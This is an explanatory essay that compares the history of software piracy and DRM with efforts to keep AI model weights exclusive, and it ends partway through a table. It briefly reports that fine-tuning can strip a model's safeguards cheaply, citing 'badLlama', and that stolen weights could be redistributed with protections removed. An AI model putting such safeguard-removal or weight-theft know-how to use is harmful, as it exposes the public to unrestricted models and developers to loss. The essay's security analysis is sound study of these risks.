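# What Software Piracy and the Failure of Digital Rights Management Suggest About Keeping AI Model Weights Exclusive

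## What is being compared when model weights are likened to pirated software?

Software piracy is the copying or use of a computer program without its owner's permission. It became a serious commercial problem around 1980, when cheap microcomputers created a mass market for programs that people could install and run without the seller's help. Publishers of software, music, films and games have tried ever since to sell files while preventing customers from copying them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar file to protect. A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a person with a working copy can run the model without the developer's involvement.

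Alec Muffett, a security engineer, is among those who watched earlier fights over copying and see the one over AI as a repeat. He counts three precedents that he saw close up: the attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films. He thinks Unix is probably the nearest to AI. Engineers also borrow from this history when they design products. The scheme in *Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression* (2025) for shipping a neural network to customers' devices resembles Widevine, which video services use to keep subscribers from saving films. The strength of the comparison depends heavily on where the file is stored and who owns the machine. Customers who bought a film on disc had the file from the day of sale, but they don't have the weights of most leading AI models.

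### Why a copy costs almost nothing

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread. A recipe is non-rival, since a thousand households can bake from it at once without using it up. Programs, songs and films are like recipes in this respect once they are in digital form. *Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2017), a review of economic research on digital technology, lists replication among five costs that the technology lowers. It puts the cost of replicating a digital good at zero, which is why such goods are often non-rival.

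Copying a digital file costs almost nothing. The file is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a computer copies it by reading every bit and writing the same bit somewhere else. A slightly weak or noisy signal still reads as a 0 or a 1, so the noise does not carry over, and the hundredth copy of a copy matches the original exactly. Cassette tapes, by contrast, picked up more hiss with each generation. The only costs are storage and the connection, and weights files, though large, are not large enough to change this. Muffett mentions people running a model with 671 billion parameters, which here means 671 billion weights, on cheap PCs. At one byte per weight, that model fills 671 gigabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second carries it in about an hour and a half. A film that fills a 4.7-gigabyte DVD takes less than forty seconds.

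The first copy is expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The owner has to earn that back from a file that anybody holding it could duplicate in an afternoon.

### What the weights are, and what a holder can do with them

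A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a great many multiplications and additions. Each small unit in it computes something like

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the numbers coming in, f is a simple fixed function and the w's are the weights. The x's change with every question that a user types. The w's do not. Training sets them: the developer's computers run through an enormous number of examples and nudge each weight, over and over, in whatever direction makes the outputs better. After training the weights stay as they are, and they hold what the model has learned. The definition in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American policy research institute, is "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI".

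A file of model weights does nothing by itself. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download, and the definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes three other things a person needs to run the model: the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the network takes in; a full description of the architecture, meaning how many units the network has and how they connect; and enough code to run the model on any input. All three are small next to the weights. A legal blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, divides a model into just two files, a run file that is ordinary software and a larger file of weights, and says the legal protection of the weights is unclear. The holder also needs a computer with enough memory and fast enough chips, which is expensive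 for the largest models.

With those in place, the holder can do most of what the developer can do. Bengio and colleagues list studying the weights, modifying them, sharing them, and using them on one's own computers or a cloud account. Modification mostly means fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen material. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safeguards, the training that leads it to decline harmful requests. Nobel and colleagues cite "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model with its safeguards removed, and say that a determined person can remove such protections for less than $200. The developer cannot control any of this or make holders accept a correction.

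The holder of a model's weights lacks the training data and the developer's training set-up. Nobel and colleagues argue that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3, because weights alone allow only tinkering. That is a little strong, since a holder with their own data and chips can continue training from the weights. If anything, though, the missing data and set-up make copied weights more like pirated software. A pirated program is usually the compiled version, which a computer can run, without the source code that programmers would need to make the next release.

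Exclusivity matters to developers because a model brings them income and influence only while others don't have it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) observes that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, so a competitor with a copy could adapt it or sell access to it and wipe out the provider's advantage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a similar risk for countries, since an adversary who steals weights could erase what may be years of technological lead. It also warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model.

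### The locks and the crack

Owners of software, music and film have long wanted the same exclusivity, and they built tools to protect it. Copy protection is any technical measure meant to stop a buyer from making a working copy, such as making a computer game start only when the original disc is in the drive.

Digital rights management (DRM) is a more elaborate form of it. The seller encrypts the file, scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the user's device enforces rules about its use. For example, a rented film might play on a tablet for two days and then stop. Ross Anderson's *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that each customer receives a licence containing the film's key, itself encrypted with a key unique to that customer, and a statement of what the customer may do. The player app recovers the film's key,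 decrypts the film and, if it works as the seller intends, follows the terms of the licence.

A licensing server is a computer, controlled by the software's owner, that a program must contact for permission to run on the user's machine. For example, an architect's drawing program might check a subscription with one over the internet before it opens. Anderson dates licensing servers to 1988. The early ones served all the machines on a company's network, so a firm could buy the right to run a program on up to 20 of them at once.

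In server-side execution, the program runs on the owner's computers and the user receives only the results. Web-based e-mail works this way, as did the computer bureaus of the mainframe era, which Anderson calls forerunners of cloud computing. A firm with a mainframe would calculate its own payroll on it, then sell that service, but not the software, to other firms.

A crack is a change to a protected program, or to the machine it runs on, that lets the program run without permission. A common example is a patched copy of that computer game, which starts with no disc in the drive. Anderson describes the usual method. A protected program calls routines that check for the disc, a licensing server or a dongle (a small device that plugs into the computer). The cracker uses a debugger, a tool for following software instruction by instruction, to find and remove those calls. The rest of the program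 works as before. With server-side execution, the program never leaves the owner's computers, so a cracker has no copy to edit.

### Held, handed over locked, or out

Any file that an owner wants to keep exclusive is in one of three situations. It is *held* if it stays on the owner's servers and users see only results. It is *handed over locked* if the customer has a copy-protected file on a machine the customer controls. It is *out* if people have it unlocked and can copy it at will, because the owner published it or because somebody stole, leaked or cracked it. The table places five familiar products in these situations. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's programs send requests to a model and receive its replies.

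| Product | Where the file sits | What the user has | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web service, such as online e-mail | The operator's servers | Results on a screen | Held |
| API model | Servers that the developer runs | Replies to requests | Held |
| Film on DVD | A disc in the buyer's home | An encrypted film and a player with a key | Handed over locked |
| Phone app with a built-in model | The customer's phone | Encrypted weights and an app that can decrypt them | Handed over locked |
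| Open-weight model | Any computer whose owner downloads it | The whole file, unlocked | Out |

The phone app is probably the least familiar of these. A developer who builds a small model into an app, so that it works offline, has sent the weights to every customer. *Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression* describes a similar arrangement for an image-compression app. The provider embeds a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, in each client's copy of the weights, then encrypts the weights, and the key is stored on the client's device. When the app runs, the device's processor uses that key to decrypt the weights and loads them onto the chip that does the calculating. The encrypted file and its key are therefore both on a machine the customer owns, much like a DVD and its player. If a developer skips the encryption, anyone who can unpack the app can copy the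 weights, whatever the licence terms.

Bengio and colleagues grade access to AI models more finely, in seven steps. In four of them, the developer keeps the weights. Outsiders cannot use a fully closed model, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. They can use the image generator Midjourney only through its own application. They can send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 through an API, and they can also fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5 through an API. In the other three steps, the weights are out. These range from published weights (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1) to unrestricted publication of weights, data and code. No step covers a locked file that customers hold, although films and games reached customers that way for decades. Much of the evidence about copy protection therefore comes from a situation in which this scale places no AI model.

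Some arrangements fall between holding a model and handing it over. Developers often run their models on rented machines, and Jain and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the providers that give up physical control of the hardware in this way. The developer controls the software, while the cloud company owns the servers and the wiring between them. To the public, such a model is held, but for the cloud company, which has the machines in its own building, it is closer to a file handed over.

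Licensing to a limited group is another awkward case. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) considers an owner who gives licensees the full weights, with a different watermark in each copy. (A mixture-of-experts model is a network divided into sub-networks, only some of which work on any given input.) If a copy turns up where it should not, the watermark can identify the licensee it came from, but it does not prevent that licensee from running or copying the file. The paper's threat model, its list of assumptions about the opponent, includes a licensee who puts the model into commercial products in breach of the agreement, or passes it to third parties, and who alters the weights to try to remove the mark. Since licensees can copy the weights, the licence agreement and the risk of exposure for anyone who breaks it keep the number of holders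 small.

A held file can get out through a theft or a leak, and a locked file can get out through a crack. Neither change can be reversed. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who already downloaded the file still has it and can post it elsewhere.

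## Why is it hard to sell a file and stop it being copied?

Encryption works very well when the sender and the receiver of a message both want to keep it from somebody else. The *Microsoft Research DRM talk* illustrates this with Alice, who writes to Bob, and Carol, who intercepts the message. Carol may know exactly which cipher they use, but she can't read the message without the key. When a company sells a film, the person it doesn't trust with the film is Bob, who has paid to see it.

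### The buyer holds every part of the lock

Suppose a company sells a film online and wants each customer to watch it but not pass it on. The sale goes like this:

1. The customer receives the encrypted film, and can copy it freely but can't watch it.
2. The customer also receives the key, usually hidden inside a player app or a chip.
3. While the film runs, the key and the unscrambled pictures both sit, at least for a moment, inside a machine in the customer's home.
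4. The customer owns that machine. Anyone with enough skill can pause the player, read its memory, replace the software beneath it or open the case.

Engineers call this the trusted client problem, the difficulty of hiding a key or enforcing a rule on a device that the opponent owns. (The "client" is the user's end of a system.) The seller can make the key harder to find, for instance by scattering pieces of it through the player's code. But the seller still has to supply the file, the key and the player, because the customer needs all three to play the file.

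The security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (2000) that a seller can never trust software on a user's computer in the way that copy-protection schemes require. One of his examples is the online game Quake. Hackers wrote bots, programs that react faster than a human player. The game's designers tried to shut the bots out with countermeasures that relied on software on the players' computers, and the hackers defeated every one.

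In an essay for *Wired*, Schneier writes that a person can buy a safe so strong that it is reasonable to lock valuables in it and hand it to a thief. He doubts that anyone can build an equally reliable DRM system on a general-purpose computer. The likely reason is that the safe never has to open while the thief has it, but a film player has to unlock the film every time the customer presses play.

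Sellers have slightly better options for protecting programs than films. Ross Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* describes expensive dongles that carried out a critical part of the program's computation, so a cracker who deleted the checks was left with a program that didn't work. The seller can't hold back any part of a film, because all of it must reach the screen. Model weights are closer to films, because once somebody has decrypted them, ordinary software can run them without the seller's app.

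### One broken copy is enough

Schneier divides attackers into average users, whom almost any lock will stop, and skilled attackers, whom no lock will stop. Most customers are average users, but a skilled attacker can put the method for breaking a lock into a point-and-click tool that they can run. They don't need the tool if somebody has already posted the unlocked file. Schneier cites Stephen King's e-book *Riding the Bullet*, which appeared in unprotected copies two days after its release.

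Four Microsoft employees turned this observation into a general argument in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital files, including a box of floppy disks that goes round a group of friends. (The word now more often means hidden websites.) They call the shared songs, films and programs "objects", and they make three assumptions:

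- Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed object in a form that permits copying.
- Users will copy objects if it is possible and interesting to do so.
- High-bandwidth channels connect users to one another.

The controversial assumption is that some users will always get a copyable version. Biddle and colleagues argue that some users, possibly experts, will overcome any lock, and that some objects will escape before the owner has locked them. Under the other two assumptions, the file then spreads quickly. If one person breaks the lock, and everyone who has the unlocked file gives it to one new person each day, more than a million people have it after twenty days.

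A copying network needs five things to run, and Biddle and colleagues observe that most anti-copying measures try to remove at least one of them.

| What the network needs | What it does | How owners have attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Brings new objects in | Copy protection |
| Transmission | Carries copies to users | Legal pressure on universities, companies and internet providers |
| Output | Lets users play or run the object | Proposals to make every player refuse files that carry a watermark |
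| Search | Helps users find what they want | Lawsuits against central indexes such as Napster's |
| Storage | Keeps objects available | Legal threats against people who share large collections |

Copy protection can prevent or delay the first leak of an unlocked copy, but it has no effect on unlocked copies already circulating. The owner therefore relies on the lock holding against every customer.

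Locks still differ in how much an attacker gains by breaking the lock on one player. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if it is "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that a method that defeats one customer's player also defeats everyone else's, as happened with DVDs. This usually happens because all the players share a secret. In a strong system, what an attacker learns from one player doesn't help against another. For example, each player may have its own key, so that breaking it means taking apart that player's chip.

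A strong system limits the damage less than it seems to. An attacker who breaks one player can unlock everything that player is entitled to play and share the results. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, described this on his blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) as "break once, infringe anywhere". A strong system is still worth having for a film studio with thousands of titles, because a broken player exposes only the titles its owner bought. It does much less for someone who owns one very valuable file that every customer receives.

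Biddle and colleagues advise vendors to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost. A song sold as a plain MP3 is as useful as a pirated one, but a locked song is less useful because the lock restricts what the customer can do with it. Extra security can therefore drive paying customers away, and Biddle and colleagues expect that a vendor will probably earn more from unprotected files. They offer little evidence for this beyond the experience of software firms whose dongle-protected programs lost sales. The claim also assumes that the free copy is easy to get. They thought that only a determined or very price-sensitive person at the time would download a film that a shop rented out for a few dollars.

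Felten pointed out that independent security experts had agreed on all of this for some years. He thought the paper drew attention largely because its authors worked for Microsoft, which had until then favoured DRM.

### How many buyers?

Biddle and colleagues use "widely distributed" to mean distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They explicitly set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which far fewer people hold. People who cite the argument often leave out this limit.

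Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that any one buyer can and will break the lock and share the file, and let N be the number of buyers. If the buyers act independently, then

chance that the lock holds = (1 − p)ᴺ

Take p to be 1 in 100,000, a figure picked only for illustration.

| Buyers | Expected number who break the lock | Chance that the lock holds |
|---|---|---|
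| 50 | 0.0005 | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

The same lock, assumed in every row, is close to useless for a product with a million buyers and looks excellent for a product with fifty. To have a 99% chance that none of a million buyers breaks the lock, the seller would need one that only about one buyer in 100 million could and would break, a thousand times better than the one assumed here.

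The 99.95% is too optimistic, partly because a short customer list may include some very capable buyers. A foreign intelligence service, for example, could buy through a front company. If one of the fifty buyers is such a front and has an even chance of breaking the lock, the lock has at most an even chance of holding, whatever the other forty-nine do. A service that succeeded would probably not post the file online, so the public might never get it, but the owner would have lost exclusivity against the rival it most feared.

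Buyers' chances of breaking the lock are also not independent. A single flaw in a common player or chip lets many of them in, and if there is no such flaw they all fail. This could make the lock somewhat safer than the table suggests when there are a million buyers. With fifty, it is more likely to make the lock less safe, because strangers who attack the same chip for another purpose may publish a method that all fifty can use. Even a 2% chance of that is forty times the 0.05% risk in the table.

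Finally, the formula covers only buyers' copies, but the owner's copies can leak too. Biddle and colleagues allow for this, noting that an object may escape before anyone has protected it. If thieves or disloyal staff have a one in ten chance of taking the file from the owner, exclusivity is at most 90% likely, even with no customers.

How copiers are connected matters as well as how many buyers there are. Biddle and colleagues say that if the darknet consists of small, isolated groups, even a weak lock is highly effective, because a break in one group doesn't reach the others. But groups often overlap. A student belongs to a family, a dormitory and perhaps a sports club, and can pass files between them. Biddle and colleagues expected popular titles to spread well through such overlapping groups even if the courts closed every public file-sharing service.

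Business customers are closer to being isolated. Biddle and colleagues consider goods sold to corporations less threatened, since most companies try to stay within the law and police their own networks. *Copyright and DRM* gives an example from 1981, when Anderson worked for a firm that sold stock control systems to retailers. Every few months the program displayed a fault number and asked the user to call technical support. The number was the customer's licence number in encrypted form, and support staff gave a password only to callers whose firm matched it. A customer who understood the trick could easily have beaten it, but in practice a junior clerk usually saw the message and phoned, and the scheme worked fine.

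A short list of customers also makes it practical to watermark each licensee's copy. Biddle and colleagues consider this more workable than having every media player look for watermarks, since only the seller has to know how the marks work. But several customers can damage the marks by comparing or averaging their copies. Companies that probably compete with each other would have to collude to do this, although a state could get several copies by buying more than once.

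### Could the program be made unreadable?

Mathematics could solve the trusted client problem if it offered a way to scramble the player's code so that customers learned nothing from reading it. It would then not matter who owned the machine. Everyday tools for this scrambling, which programmers call obfuscation, bury the important instructions among useless ones. This slows a human reader but is a poor defence against software built to find those instructions.

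In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked whether a tool could give a much stronger guarantee. The tool would turn any program into a "virtual black box" that does the same job. Anything a person could efficiently work out from the scrambled code, they could also work out by sending the program inputs and looking at the outputs. A seller could then hand over a program and reveal no more than if it had stayed on the seller's server.

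They proved that no tool can do this for all programs. A simplified version of the argument uses a program with three long random strings, *a*, *b* and *c*, built into it. The program does the following:

- If the input is *a*, it outputs *b*.
- If the input is itself a program, it runs that program on *a*, and outputs *c* if the result is *b*.
- For any other input, it outputs nothing.

Somebody who can only send inputs to the program could learn *c* only by a lucky guess at one of the random strings. With a copy, they can feed the program to itself. The program tests whether its input turns *a* into *b*, and since the copy does, it outputs *c*. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled version must still do what the original did. The full proof goes further, with programs whose entire source code anyone can reconstruct from any working version.

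Barak and colleagues extended the result to tools that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately. Under widely believed assumptions, it also holds for quite simple programs, including shallow networks of units that add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Neural networks use similar units, but the theorem shows only that some of these shallow networks cannot be obfuscated.

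The theorem therefore rules out a universal tool that meets this one definition. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and say that some other precise kind of unintelligibility could still be useful for protecting software. The proof doesn't show that any particular film player or language model is easy to read. In a non-technical essay, Barak explains that without a definition a product could meet, somebody builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, somebody breaks it, and the industry builds another. Testing doesn't help much, because an attacker will try inputs the testers never thought of.

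Cryptographers have since made progress on a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of equal size do the same thing, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called a 2020 theoretical breakthrough an amazing result but "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking several days.

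The technique is better in 2026 but still far from useful for this purpose. In *Diamond iO*, a preprint revised in June 2026, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that they have made one step of the process at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but they still describe the technique as far from practical because another step remains very slow. The *Machina iO* roadmap from PSE, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, sets a goal for the third quarter of 2026 of obfuscating programs that take at least 64 bits of input. Sixty-four bits is only eight letters of text, and people routinely give language models whole documents. Security is also in doubt. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that all current candidates based on lattices, the mathematics that cryptographers hope will withstand quantum computers, depend on new assumptions, many of which other researchers have already broken.

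Even perfect obfuscation would not stop copying by itself. A customer who can't read a program can still duplicate it and run the duplicate on another machine. Obfuscation could make it impossible to remove a check that stops the program from running without fresh permission, but that permission would have to come from something outside the file that the seller controls, such as a licensing server or a chip that nobody can clone.

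### Copying what comes out

A film has one more weakness, which no improvement to the player can fix. Customers have to see and hear the film, and anything people can see and hear they can record. Engineers call this the analog hole, after the analog signals that carried pictures and sound to televisions and loudspeakers. Biddle and colleagues noted that a video-capture card costing about $100 was enough to record and share cable or satellite broadcasts. Encryption kept out people who hadn't subscribed, but it didn't stop subscribers from recording what they received. The recording loses a little quality, but it is then an ordinary digital file that can be copied without further loss.

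Software's output reveals much less of the product. A person who films a chess program playing a thousand games does not get a copy of the program. Saving a language model's replies does not copy the model either, but the replies can be used as training data. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate another using its outputs, which requires neither access to the original's weights nor bypassing any technical protection.

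## How were locks on software, music and film broken, and how soon?

By 2002, hackers had broken every copy-protection system deployed for software, according to Biddle and colleagues. DRM systems for other kinds of file had typically lasted months to years. These times run from the day a product goes on sale to the day somebody publishes a working break, and they can mislead. Attackers sometimes keep a break secret, so a lock may have failed earlier than the record shows. A lock may also last for years because few people have tried to break it.

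### Disk tricks, dongles and activation

A program can distinguish a licensed machine from an unlicensed one only if it can detect a difference between them. Minicomputers, the office machines of the 1970s, had serial numbers in their processors. Early microcomputers had none, so software firms had to find or create a difference. *Copyright and DRM* describes how they did it.

Many programs' installers marked part of the hard disk as faulty and hid an essential piece of the program there. Standard copying tools skipped that part, so the copy didn't work. Other programs required the original floppy disk, which firms made hard to duplicate by formatting it strangely or burning holes in it with a laser. Dongles also made the program depend on an object that was hard to copy. The simplest held a serial number. With the most common kind, the program sent the dongle a number and checked that the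 right response came back.

Crackers rarely needed to copy the protected disk or the dongle, because they could delete the code that checked for it. Anderson recalls that hobbyists did this for sport and raced to put unprotected versions online after a launch. Some paying customers also used the cracked versions, which were easier to back up and often more reliable. Microsoft tried to scare crackers off in its early programs. If Word detected a debugger, it displayed the message "The tree of evil bears bitter fruit. Now trashing program disk" and made the floppy drive grind.

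Firm dates for these breaks are hard to find. The hobbyists' race suggests that popular programs were cracked quickly, and by about the end of the 1980s most vendors had stopped trying to protect mass-market software by technical means. Cracking was only one reason, as dongles for different programs also interfered with one another, and disk tricks got in the way of backups and later set off antivirus alarms. Dongles that did part of the program's work were the exception, but they cost too much for cheap software. Makers of expensive design programs moved to licensing servers. A cracker could still defeat these by taking the program apart, though this became harder as programs grew, and large firms had little interest in cracked software after the industry had sued a few of them.

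Many cheaper programs required the customer to type in a serial number. This gives little protection by itself, because a buyer can share the number with others. Serial numbers became more useful once programs registered themselves online and the vendor could see which numbers appeared too often. Microsoft found this way that a third of the copies of Office sold in Germany were counterfeit. It traced them to a small factory near Cambridge, England, where almost all the staff believed they worked for a genuine Microsoft supplier.

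Product activation ties the serial number to one computer. The program takes a fingerprint of the machine's parts and sends it to the vendor's server, which approves or refuses the installation. Anderson worked on a forerunner in 1989 that didn't use the internet. It recorded the extension cards, the memory and the type of printer, and told the user to phone the helpline if these changed too much. The best-known later example is Windows XP, which Microsoft released in October 2001. By most accounts, which are hard to confirm, copies that needed no activation were circulating before the release date, because Microsoft had given large companies a version that skipped activation and somebody leaked a company's key.

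### The DVD lock

The history of the DVD lock is better documented, because the film studios sued a hacker magazine over it and a federal judge in New York set out the facts in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000). In 1996 the studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted the sound and pictures on each disc, and they began selling DVDs in the United States early in 1997. Some of the keys were on the disc and others in the player, and only a machine with both could show the film. Hundreds of manufacturers received licences to build players, on condition that the players did not allow copying.

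In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed player and found the algorithm and the keys. They wrote DeCSS, a program that turned the film on a protected disc into an ordinary file. CSS had lasted about two and a half years. One licensee, Xing Technology, had left its keys exposed, according to Sound & Vision's *Judge Says "No" to DVD Copy Control Association*.

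The studios needed every manufacturer of DVD players to hide its keys well, but the manufacturers had mixed motives. Customers preferred players that let them turn off region codes, which stopped a disc from one part of the world playing on a machine from another. According to Anderson, every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, because customers would like it and Hollywood would be busy attacking the firm that made the most insecure one.

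The cipher was also weak. To satisfy American export rules, its keys were 40 bits long, giving about 1.1 trillion possibilities. The designers had worked in a rush, and mistakes cut the effective length to 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, which a home computer could try quickly. Specialists knew that CSS was vulnerable by the time DVDs went on sale. Once the algorithm was public, blocking Xing's keys on new discs would have achieved little, because anyone could work out other keys.

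The lock on DVDs probably lasted as long as it did because there would have been little point in breaking it in 1997. Biddle and colleagues note that it was broken very soon after compression, storage and bandwidth had made it practical to share films, and the evidence in court fits this. A decrypted film took up 4.3 to 6 gigabytes, too much for most people to send or store. A newer program, DivX, could shrink it to about 650 megabytes, which fitted on a blank CD costing a dollar. Even then, the studios' expert spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the pictures, and took about six hours to swap one film for another over the internet.

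Anderson explains it differently. Shops were replacing PCs that had CD drives with PCs that had DVD drives, and no licensed player existed for Linux, the free operating system. Linux users had to break CSS or go back to Windows. Johansen gave this as his motive, although DeCSS ran only on Windows and the judge was sceptical. On either account, CSS lasted two and a half years less because it was hard to break than because it took that long for people to want to break it.

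Testing the players in advance didn't help much. In the 1990s Intel paid Anderson's group at Cambridge to spend two weeks attacking a prototype of its tool for obscuring the code of software players. The group got about halfway, and Intel told its customers that Cambridge couldn't break it. Johansen later broke it after a month's work on the code.

### Blu-ray, HD DVD and the repairable lock

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) addressed both faults. It was the lock for Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, which first went on sale in 2006. It used AES, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys that nobody has broken in practice, and it gave the industry a way to recover when a player's keys leaked.

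Each player holds a set of device keys, which it uses with a block of data on the disc, called the header, to calculate the key that unlocks the film. If attackers publish a player's device keys, the licensing authority revokes them by issuing a new header for future discs that doesn't work with those keys. Discs already sold keep their old headers, so the published keys still unlock them.

The hard part is shutting out one player without sending a separate message to each of the others. Slides from a 2007 conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, trace the AACS method to a tree of keys that Naor, Naor and Lotspiech proposed in 2001. Anderson describes a simpler tree from pay television. It is like the chart of a knockout tournament with ten million subscribers along the bottom. Every position on the chart has its own key, and a subscriber's card holds the keys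 on the path from its place to the top. To shut out one subscriber, the operator encrypts the new key for the branches that don't include him. The chart has about 24 levels and each needs about two messages, so the operator can cut off one of the ten million subscribers with fewer than fifty messages.

The cipher and the tree both worked, but software players on ordinary PCs left the keys in memory, where hobbyists found them. Cracks for individual discs appeared in December 2006, about eight months after the first discs went on sale. In February 2007 hobbyists published a key that opened every disc released up to then.

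The repair took three months, according to *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The authority had promised manufacturers ninety days' notice before it blacklisted their keys, so that they could update their players. The first discs with the new header were due in shops in May 2007. Days before, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its product to open them. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted all the others.

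The authority could identify SlySoft's key by studying the product. A reader of the post suggested pressing a test disc that only half the possible keys would open, checking whether SlySoft's program could copy it, and repeating the test on the keys that remained. Ten such discs would identify one key among about a thousand. But blacklisting that key meant another ninety-day wait. Princeton CITP estimated that even with better contracts, pressing and shipping new discs would take at least several weeks, and an attacker with several keys in reserve could release them one at a time.

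Freedom to Tinker explained that attackers could keep a device key secret and publish only title keys, each of which opens a single film. This made it harder for the authority to tell which player to blacklist. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) argued that even if the authority identified the player, it would have reason to hesitate. A blacklisted key is useless for future discs, so the attacker loses nothing by publishing it, and that opens every older disc. The authority therefore had to weigh protecting new discs against exposing the old ones that were still closed. Attackers who understood this could publish title keys just slowly enough to keep the authority from blacklisting their device key.

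Freedom to Tinker reported that the popular copying tools could still open every disc as of the fourth generation of keys. The later dates come mostly from users' forums and are less certain. They suggest that one set of keys in 2008 was broken on the day its discs came out and another after five days. Two more sets took about six months to become public, though commercial tools may have opened those discs sooner.

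Some of the demand for these tools came from honest customers. The Freedom to Tinker post describes a laboratory that had an HD DVD drive and discs but, as far as the writer knew, no monitor that AACS would accept, so he couldn't watch films he had paid for. SlySoft sold its software to people with the same problem.

### Music

Record companies had sold unencrypted songs on compact discs since the 1980s. For years only the size of the files protected them, since a CD holds about 650 megabytes. The MP3 format shrank a song to a few megabytes, and by 1998 MP3 files made up some 40% of network traffic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By the time locked downloads arrived, people could already get the same songs unlocked, so it is hard to learn much from how long the locks lasted. Biddle and colleagues made the same point about DRM in general.

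Microsoft designed its system, Windows Media Rights Management, so that it could be repaired after a break. Microsoft put the code that handled the keys in a component it could replace through Windows updates, and it kept moving the code, which might be in the part of Windows that deals with errors one month and in an obscure driver the next. From time to time attackers worked out how the component worked, and Microsoft changed it again. Apple did much the same with FairPlay, the lock on songs from its iTunes store. Programs that removed the lock appeared every so often, and Apple upgraded iTunes in response. By general accounts, the first of these programs came out in November 2003, about seven months after the store opened, and it saved the song after Apple's own software had decrypted it.

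Compact discs were harder to lock because they had to play on millions of machines that could not decrypt anything. In 2005 Sony BMG tried to protect its CDs with software called XCP. When a customer first put a disc into a PC, a licence agreement appeared, and the computer ejected the disc if the customer refused. If the customer accepted, XCP installed a rootkit, a program that hides itself deep in the operating system. The rootkit intercepted all use of the CD drive and stopped other media players from playing Sony's music. Microsoft classified it as malware and removed it from customers' machines. Sony's package also contained code that infringed other people's copyrights. XCP had no effect on computers that never ran it, so it harmed buyers who accepted the licence, while anyone with a different kind of machine could copy the songs as before.

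By 2009 the largest download stores, including Apple's, were selling songs as unlocked files. Economists later used this change to measure how the locks had affected sales. Subscription services kept their locks, since a subscriber who could save every song would have little reason to keep paying.

### Streamed video

Video services also kept their locks. In 2014 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, went ahead with an extension that lets a protected module inside the browser get keys from an online licensing server. Browsers now need such a module to support services such as Netflix. Several use Google's Widevine, while Apple's Safari uses a version of FairPlay. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, held out longest among the major browser makers but gave in after concluding that most of its users would otherwise switch.

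Streaming avoids the delay that weakened AACS, because there are no old discs in people's homes and the service's server can refuse a module with a known flaw on the same day. Streaming locks can still be broken, however. By general accounts, a researcher broke the weakest grade of Widevine, which relies on software alone, in January 2019.

Copies still appear quickly, reportedly within hours or days for popular new series, although careful measurements are scarce. Only one subscriber has to recover the keys or record what the player shows. The lock does stop most other subscribers from saving films and cancelling, which is enough for a service that sells monthly access to a changing catalogue.

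### How long they lasted, and why

The table gives the time from first sale to first public break. A dagger (†) marks a date or duration that comes from general accounts rather than from a court record, a research group or someone who worked on such systems.

| Lock | On sale from | First public break | Time it held | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk tricks | Early 1980s | No firm date | Unknown, probably short | Crackers deleted the check |
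| Dongles | 1980s | No firm date | Unknown | Crackers deleted the check, unless the dongle did part of the work |
| Windows XP activation | October 2001† | Before release† | None† | Leaked corporate key |
| CSS (DVD) | Early 1997 | Late September 1999 | About 2½ years | Keys found in a player, weak cipher |
| AACS, individual discs | April 2006† | December 2006 | About 8 months† | Keys found in software players |
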